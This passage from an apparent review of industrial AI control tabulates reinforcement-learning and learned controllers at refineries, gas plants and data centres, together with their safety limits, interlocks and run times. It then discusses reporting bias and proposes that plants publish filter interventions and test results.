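| Yokkaichi column | Reinforcement learning | Rule-based limits, alarms, interlocks, off switch | Over four years | Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials |
| Kawasaki refinery | Learned prediction, as of 2021 | Output limits, interlocks, safety valves in the 2021 design | Since 2023 and 2024 | ENEOS |
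| Fadhili gas plant | Reinforcement learning | The plant's existing safety functions | Under evaluation in 2025 | Trade press, after a company announcement |
| Evonik Oxeno | Advisory models | Operator decides | None | Evonik |
| Google data centres | Learned prediction; type disputed | Two sets of limits, automatic failover, operator exit | Months, by August 2018 | DeepMind and Google |
| Two commercial cooling plants | Reinforcement learning | Forecast filter, automatic and manual disconnection | Alternate days for three months | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
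| Commercial data centre | Offline reinforcement learning | Temperature penalties in training | 2,000 hours | The developers |
| Darmstadt factory | Reinforcement learning | Fallback on measured temperature | Three days | University researchers |
| VivaWild | Two reinforcement-learning agents | Correction of unsafe actions | Since July 2025 | The developers |

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists other real deployments, but one set of experiments lasted only 1 to 1.5 hours. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds a persistent gap between simulation studies and industrial use, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about cooling.

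In most of these cases, the company that built or uses the controller also reports the results. Such companies have little reason to publicise a controller they tried and removed, so successes are probably over-represented. The one clear disappointment comes from a university. Companies also make competing claims to be first. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), an executive of the plastics maker Borouge International calls a live trial the petrochemical industry's first AI autonomous operations, although ENEOS had begun continuous operation at Kawasaki more than three years earlier. The trial is directly relevant to filters because it tested software that handles abnormal situations, but the announcement gives no figures on interventions.

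A plant could fill much of this gap by publishing, from its own logs, the hours run under the policy, the number of checks, and every block, correction and stop with its cause. For each stop, engineers would add their later judgement of whether the plant had been in danger. Real faults are too rare to measure the filter's miss rate from logs, so engineers could test the filter on recorded or simulated faults while the policy is disconnected, and publish how many it caught and how many minutes it left for the handover.
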